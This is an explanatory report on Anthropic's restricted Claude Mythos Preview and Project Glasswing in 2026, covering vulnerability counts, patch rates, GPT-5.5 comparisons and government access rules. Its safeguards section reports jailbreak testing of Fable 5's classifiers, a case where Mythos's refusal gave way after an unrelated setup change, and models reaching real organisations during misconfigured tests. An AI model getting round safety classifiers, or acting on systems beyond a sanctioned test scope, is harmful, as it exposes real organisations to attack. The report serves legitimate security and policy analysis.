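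By 2026, o3 was no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. In July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. In June 2026, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology and cybersecurity, and at first gave them only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026)).

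Open models have followed, including Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open model should match GPT-5.6 on such tasks between late October 2026 and late January 2027. A developer that used the best open model as its baseline would then find that publishing a model at OpenAI's High level added very little risk.

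## Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026: what the restricted period yielded

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos was better at this than all but the most skilled people and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level before long, perhaps including some that would take fewer precautions. It therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could start fixing the flaws.

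### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or run code on someone else's machine. The attacker does this with an exploit, an input or small program built to take advantage of the mistake. A patch corrects the code, but it protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

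Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The developers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

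The clearest advance over Anthropic's earlier models was in writing exploits. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment with known flaws in Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

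*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

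### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, had 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later put the total at about 50. Participants were to use the model to scan their own software and the open-source code that others rely on. A small hospital without access to the model could still benefit by installing any resulting patches.

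Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would have to pay, and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and partners could spend them only on Mythos. Volunteers who repair open-source software needed the much smaller donations more than the credits. By late May, Anthropic reported that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

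Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. They included operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems, who had been mostly missing from the first group. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic released a public version of the model a week later, so the new members had a head start of at most seven days. Their advantage in security work could last longer, because the public version blocked most such work.

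### What the partners found

Anthropic published the first totals on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The totals come from several organisations, and outsiders can check some more easily than others.

| Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | Anthropic, adding up its partners' counts |
| 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox |
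| 2,000 bugs at Cloudflare, 400 of them high or critical | Cloudflare, as Anthropic reported it |
| First completion of two simulated network attacks | AISI |

The Firefox figure is the most reliable because Mozilla had fixed the flaws as well as found them. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying that its team had been working on AI-found flaws around the clock since February. Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos led to the 271 in Firefox 150. PPC Land reports that 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

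The jump from 22 to 271 Firefox flaws overstates how much better the model was, because Mozilla had also gained experience and used software that let the model run code and discard any suspected flaw it could not reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models with part of its wider security work. The gain was in finding so many flaws in a few months, since Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

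Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, ran Mythos on more than fifty of its code repositories. Mythos found 2,000 bugs, of which only a fifth were serious. Anthropic says that Cloudflare's team considered its false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. SecurityBrief adds that Cloudflare still had to review many doubtful findings by hand, particularly in programs written in C and C++. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, since human testers also raise false alarms.

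The total of 10,000 is much harder to check. Anthropic published no list, because security researchers customarily keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install a patch. Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software gives a rough idea of the possible error. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent deserved that rating. If the partners' counts relied on the model's ratings and had the same error, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would be serious. The correction would be smaller if partners checked their findings first, as they may have done. The total also doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, and makers had patched only a small fraction of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

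The research organisation Epoch AI counted the serious flaws in public records from 21 notable organisations. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the count was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This fits Anthropic's account, but Epoch AI points out that the partners were also spending far more on searching for flaws. Even with an older model, Anthropic's credits could have produced part of the increase.

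### Safeguards for the public version

Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. In April, it had said it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to introduce them with an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less damage than with Mythos. Opus 4.6 had no system for blocking cyber requests. By June, an outside tester could compare Fable 5's protections with those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

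Cloudflare's experience showed why Anthropic could not rely on Mythos Preview's own refusals. The model refused to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's setup. In another project, it found and confirmed flaws but would not write an exploit to demonstrate them.

Anthropic used classifiers to check Fable 5's requests and answers for content about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detected one of these, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but the new ones diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

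Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user who slightly tricks a classifier may get help with an ordinary debugging task that it would normally block, but should still be some way from getting help with an attack. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

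The classifiers diverted requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. That average includes people writing letters or planning holidays, so security professionals would have had requests diverted far more often. The figure also doesn't measure the classifiers' accuracy. As with the GPT-2 detector, if malicious sessions are rare, most of the sessions the classifiers interrupt will be harmless.

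Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. It also reported that Fable complied with none of another outside tester's direct requests for help with cyberattacks, including those that used 30 known tricks. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out and aimed to make them slow and expensive. It also began keeping all traffic on the new models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

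On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release, and a week later it said that it had them. It is unlikely to have solved the problem it described on 2 June, making safeguards both strong and precise, in seven days. In Fable 5 it largely gave up precision. That compromise may have been available earlier, although Anthropic still had to build and test the classifiers. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it because of a US government order.

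### How close was GPT-5.5?

The nominal delay, from the announcement of Mythos to the release of Fable 5, lasted 63 days. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around 23 April, about 16 days after the announcement, and the two models performed similarly in early tests. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos, a difference that means almost nothing with so few attempts.

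That comparison used an early version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 for GPT-5.5. Even this gap could be due to chance, since two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

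Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (margin of error 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Despite these wide margins, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and that some earlier comparisons had missed this because both models scored near the maximum. It found no comparably good test of finding flaws in source code. GPT-5.5 was therefore arguably a substitute for Mythos in looking for flaws, but probably a weaker one for building attacks.

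The public also got GPT-5.5 with restrictions. Running an exploit for a published flaw is a normal way to check that a patch works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that when a user asked for one, the public version blocked the request or offered a safer alternative, such as a program that checks whether a computer runs an affected version.

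Trusted Access for Cyber was OpenAI's scheme for letting vetted defenders do more:

| Version | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | General work, with the standard restrictions on cyber requests |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malicious software and testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, from 7 May | A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on live systems to test their defences |

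With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber would. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Higher access levels required stricter checks on users, and from 1 June OpenAI required stronger account security for its most permissive models. Defenders outside Project Glasswing could apply for a fairly similar tool from April, which reduced the advantage of belonging to Anthropic's group.

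### The group that got in on the first day

Members of a private Discord channel, who were outside the approved group, told Bloomberg that they had gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the day of the announcement (Tech Brew, 2026). They guessed the model's web address and went through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

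Fortune (2026) adds that the group's guess used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly used Mythos continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story was published. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems.

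This was a failure of the restriction, but a smaller one than the LLaMA leak. The group could use the model on servers but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have its weights, so Anthropic could shut the group out. The group had already had access for two weeks, compared with about three hours for the artists who opened up Sora. Since a few enthusiasts got in by guessing an address, a state intelligence service might have done the same and, unlike this group, would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

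The length of the effective delay therefore depends on what one counts as the end:

| Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised users reach Mythos | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with restrictions on cyber requests | about 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, with cyber requests blocked | 63 |

Sixteen days is a reasonable figure for the delay before the public could use a model of roughly this general ability, but it is too short for exploit writing, the ability that worried Anthropic. Someone who wanted a working exploit had to get around OpenAI's restrictions in April and Anthropic's in June. The title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the June release accurately. Anthropic kept the version without those restrictions, Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, so the delay for exploit writing had not officially ended.

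The partners' head start was also longer than the gap between the two announcements, because many had used Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. Willison traced the OpenBSD repair to 25 March, four weeks before the release of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla shipped its 271 repairs in April. When Dario Amodei said that Anthropic held the model back for four months, he was probably counting some of this earlier period.

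### Publicity and computing capacity

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was selling a competing model, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he accepted some safety concerns as legitimate but thought fear was an effective way to justify keeping AI in a few hands. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters. Within weeks, OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, which suggests that it took the danger seriously, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives were pure.

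Willison thought the caution was justified, partly because of what open-source maintainers were saying, though he agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly rubbish until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the file-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Neither man had a stake in promoting Mythos. But the reports they described arrived before its announcement, and many were presumably written with public models, so their evidence is stronger for a general danger from AI than for anything special about Mythos.

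Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI also told investors the delay was due to a shortage of computing capacity. This claim also comes from a competitor, but Anthropic's own terms give it some support. After their credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Even at the lower price, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity.

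A model that was expensive to run would have been hard to offer to everyone in April. But limited capacity doesn't explain why Anthropic built the classifiers or tolerated users' complaints about blocked requests in June. The company probably delayed release for both capacity and safety reasons, and nothing it has published shows how long it would have waited for either alone. Its stated condition for release was about safeguards, but included no threshold outsiders could check and no required number of repairs.

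### Could older models find the same flaws?

The most detailed case against Anthropic's account comes from Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE runs a competing system for finding flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he extracted the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only the larger gpt-oss worked out the whole problem.

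Recognising a flaw in a few lines is much easier than finding those lines among hundreds of thousands of files. A reader also pointed out that the smaller gpt-oss still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the patch. Fort then ran six models three times each on the patched code. Only the larger gpt-oss was right every time, and three of the others were wrong every time. A tool that made such mistakes would send maintainers too many false alarms to handle. Fort answers that a good system around the model can choose which code to examine and filter out the mistakes, and that this system matters more than the model.

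Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This shows that Mythos missed some flaws, but not that AISLE's system would have found everything Mythos did. In curl, which several AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, though curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

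Cloudflare's experience suggests that Mythos was better than earlier models at combining bugs into a working attack. The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains* reports that earlier models had found similar individual bugs there but failed to combine them. Mythos also tested its exploits by running them. Working exploits help defenders too, because they prove that a flaw is real and show which minor bugs are dangerous in combination. Fort's experiments did not have the small models build and run a complete attack, and he acknowledges that Mythos may have an advantage there.

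If the sceptics are right that public models could already find flaws, the restriction kept less from attackers than Anthropic implied. Defenders could use public models too. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were, and the businesses were fixing their own code, which is quicker than asking volunteers to make fixes. They did not need to be in Project Glasswing, although Anthropic says the project had prompted many organisations to start looking for flaws.

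## How many of the flaws found with Mythos were repaired by November 2026

By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12 per cent. The companies in Project Glasswing found many more, but hardly any have said how many they repaired.

### From a suspected flaw to a safe computer

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a dashboard and explains there how it handles each flaw. A model first produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. This takes mostly computing time, so Anthropic can scan many projects at once, but the later stages depend on people.

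For most serious candidates, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates from six months of scanning, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000. Some confirmed flaws then go unreported for a while because nobody has time to report them, and in May 827 serious ones were waiting.

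To repair a flaw, maintainers have to understand it, change the code without breaking programs that rely on it, test the change and release it. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Finally, users have to install the patch. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release the repair, even if no one has installed it. After the release, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* therefore advises organisations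 to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

### Open-source repairs in May and November

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first public totals for reports and patches. They cover flaws of every severity, as the November totals do:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
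| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of all reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and judged 6,009 of them valid, but had reported fewer than a third of the valid ones. Some of the rest were still in a backlog, and others were flaws that someone else had already reported.

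In May, Anthropic gave more prominence to serious flaws. It had reported 530 of them, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14 per cent. That share is not directly comparable with November's 12 per cent, because the two figures cover different severities. Across all severities, the patched share doubled between May and November.

The number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled over the same 164 days, from 1,499 to 4,458. The total reported grew by about 21 a day and the total patched by about 3.

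Anthropic said the figure in May was low partly because maintainers were still early in the 90 days it normally allowed before publishing a flaw's details. By November those 90 days had passed for all 1,596 reports sent by May, so timing no longer explained a low figure. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, only 39 per cent of them would have been patched. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates, and it probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

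Patrick Garrity, who tracks Anthropic's findings for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, counted about 2,300 reported flaws in early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). More than half of the flaws in the November total had therefore been reported within about the previous two months, leaving less time to repair them.

The totals also include flaws that other Claude models found, some of them before April, so they overstate what Mythos Preview contributed. Of the 629 patches, 532 were added to the count after 22 May, when GPT-5.5 had been public for about a month. The restricted period gave Anthropic time to find and report flaws, but maintainers released most of the known patches after that period had arguably ended.

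### Why VulnCheck counted only 217 repairs

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that 217 of 37,966 flaws had been fixed, less than 0.6 per cent, and called this a "staggering failure". Poireault (2026) brought the count to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not answered his questions by publication.

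VulnCheck took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry per finding. At first an entry shows little more than a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the ledger listed 217 of the 629 flaws with a patch as "fixed".

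| 2026 | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May to June | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only when it publishes the details, normally some weeks after the patch. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 27 fixed entries, and the Atlantic Council counted 27 entries with published details.

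If that is right, the ledger lists far fewer repairs than have been made. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard total rose by 208 in that time. So 629 is the better estimate of repairs, although outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for about two-thirds of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a similar objection in May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found something "fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

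VulnCheck's percentage also divides the repairs by all candidates, most of which nobody had reviewed. Maintainers can't repair flaws that haven't been reported to them. The percentage fairly describes how little of the whole list had led to a repair, but it combines Anthropic's backlog of candidates to review with the maintainers' backlog of flaws to repair.

VulnCheck also counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates, up from 2 duplicates in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump mostly reflects Anthropic cleaning up its records. VulnCheck instead took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first.

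In September, VulnCheck counted 18 flaws with published details that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for its worry. Reporting those flaws earlier would have warned maintainers sooner, and each month a flaw waits to be reported makes it more likely that someone else, including an attacker, will find it. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything on its list at its rate up to then.

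VulnCheck doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings (6,009 of 6,376) were real. Only about a sixth of all candidates had been reviewed, and the findings counted as real include some that had already been reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The share of reports that are both new and worth acting on is therefore likely to be lower.

Claude also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. This affects the count of 530 serious flaws in Anthropic's May figures, because the company used Claude's rating for reports that had skipped outside review.

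### What curl's maintainers made of 45 reports

On 8 October, Anthropic launched *OSS Scanner*, an opt-in service that gives open-source projects free, regular scans and sends the reports straight to the maintainers without human review. The company intends it for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports. The service gets around the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic by leaving the reviewing to the maintainers.

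The file-transfer program curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports at once, one rated medium and 44 low. Four days later, VulnCheck wrote that curl had published 34 of them and rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, with six confirmed as low severity and nine still undecided. By 18 November the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives as follows:

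| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

A rejection therefore usually meant that the bug was real but did not threaten security. Only 11 per cent of the 45 reports described a vulnerability, but 41 described something worth repairing. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

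VulnCheck cites curl as another reason to doubt the 94.2 per cent rate, but that rate applies to findings that outside firms had reviewed, and the curl reports had not been reviewed. They are better evidence about the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers. If many of those also describe harmless bugs, some of the flaws that Anthropic counts as unrepaired may never need a security patch. Curl may be an extreme case, though, because it is so heavily checked.

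The curl team had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, much faster than most projects would, but it took a lot of work. Stenberg passed the reports on over several days to soften the effect on the team, and he complained that the reports were far too long. Most described problems that no user had run into. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

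Anthropic was only one source of such reports. According to the Atlantic Council, the rate of security reports to curl had doubled in a year. KIberblick notes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Reporting a serious flaw publicly would be dangerous, because attackers could read the report before a patch existed.

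### What the Glasswing companies repaired

The largest total comes from Anthropic's partners, who mostly searched their own software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of these flaws high or critical in severity.

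Only some of the partners answered the survey behind these figures. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the true impact to be at least five times higher. That might be right, but companies with impressive results may have been more willing to answer, so scaling up from their answers could overstate the total. The partners may also have used different standards for what counts as a flaw, and curl's experience suggests that the standard matters a great deal.

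Neither report gives the number of verified flaws that were repaired. If the partners had repaired only 1 per cent of the 129,000, that would be 1,290 repairs, about twice the known total for open-source software. Most of the uncertainty about what Project Glasswing achieved is therefore about how many flaws the partners repaired.

Mozilla's 271 repaired Firefox flaws are still the clearest count from a named partner. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release. It also said that Microsoft expected its releases to keep getting larger for some time, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These reports suggest that the companies were repairing many flaws, but they don't show how many of those flaws were found with Mythos or how many known flaws were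 still open.

Companies can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers can repair theirs. Flaws in code that several companies share are harder to repair, because someone has to tell the maintainers. Until May, Anthropic's terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). The revised terms let them share findings with open-source maintainers, regulators and the public. If partners had followed the old rule strictly, it would have delayed some repairs outside their own products during the weeks when early access was most useful.

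### Money, better reports and automatic patches

Some remedies funded open-source security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers deal with the reports. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic itself donated $4 million, of which $2.5 million went to two security initiatives through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used programs.

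Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a larger fund that followed in August, made up of $35 million in credits for using Claude. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that credits help projects that already have people to run the model but don't supply those people. It adds that new European rules gave organisations that support open-source projects further duties from September, including reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

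One aim of the fund is to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Many of the flaws with published details are memory errors, such as writing data past the end of the space set aside for it. A program built to prevent such errors doesn't need a separate patch for each place where one might occur. Rebuilding software this way is slow, but it would save maintainers from handling thousands of similar reports.

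Another remedy is to send maintainers fewer, better-checked reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project and checks every finding before reporting it, says that 80 per cent of its 120 findings in 15 projects now have a fix.

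That is far above Anthropic's 12 per cent, although both sent about eight reports per project. Better checking, the age of the reports or the choice of projects could each explain part of the difference. KIberblick is also reporting on its own work.

In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. Under the same policy, it now aims to publish the details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, down from 90 days in May. Publishing sooner puts pressure on slow maintainers and warns users earlier. But for a project that already has too many reports, it makes it more likely that attackers will get the details before there is a patch.

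AI models can also write patches. Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses suggests one for each flaw it finds, but a person has to approve every patch before it goes in. Stenberg found that a few of the patches suggested for curl were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the repair. The patch in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability that the report described. The Hacker News cites the security companies 1Password and Veracode as saying that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. Automatic patches save some typing, but understanding each change was already the slow part, and maintainers still have to do it.

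### Evidence of attacks

VulnCheck found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited two of them. One let strangers read the database of Ghost, a system for publishing websites. The other let them forge a login session on Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files.

VulnCheck treats two in 442 as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and it may be right, since many of the flaws are minor or hard for an attacker to reach. But successful repair would also produce a low number. Flaws often enter the catalogue when a patch is already available, so these 442 are among those most likely to have been fixed. Comparing them with flaws of the same age and severity that other people found would help distinguish between the two explanations.

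The count can also miss attacks, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed and most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates have no CVE number. If a criminal found and used a flaw without a number, it would not appear among the 442.

November was also early for such a count. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the ratings company Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. At that speed, many computers would still be open in November to a flaw that maintainers had repaired in September.

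Attackers had also had little time to run comparable models without a developer's restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones implies that they would have caught up with GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks only between late August and late November.

In the clearest reports of large attacks on open-source software in 2026, the attackers went after maintainers' accounts and the systems that publish new versions, so repairing every flaw that Mythos found in the code would not have kept them out. The Atlantic Council describes malicious packages that copy themselves from one project to another, including an outbreak in June called Miasma. Palo Alto Networks' researchers linked recent incidents of this kind to tens of thousands of affected code repositories and thought that AI might have written some of the malware.

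According to TNW, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The accident shows that models of this kind can affect real systems as well as simulated ones, but it is not evidence of misuse, because no criminal was involved.

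## Delays set by the US government from June 2026

Before June 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves how long to hold a model back. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked them to give the government early access to their most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology, to Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them for all users.

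### What the order asks for

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals partly with cyber defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the protection of military and other national security networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had the same time to issue instructions for protecting civilian federal systems. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate their searches for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches to distribute first.

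The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and to design a voluntary scheme with developers for access to new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who get it next. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

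Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the 30 days as access before public release. The order places them before release to the trusted partners, and it does not set how long the partners have access before the public does. The public could therefore wait longer than a month.

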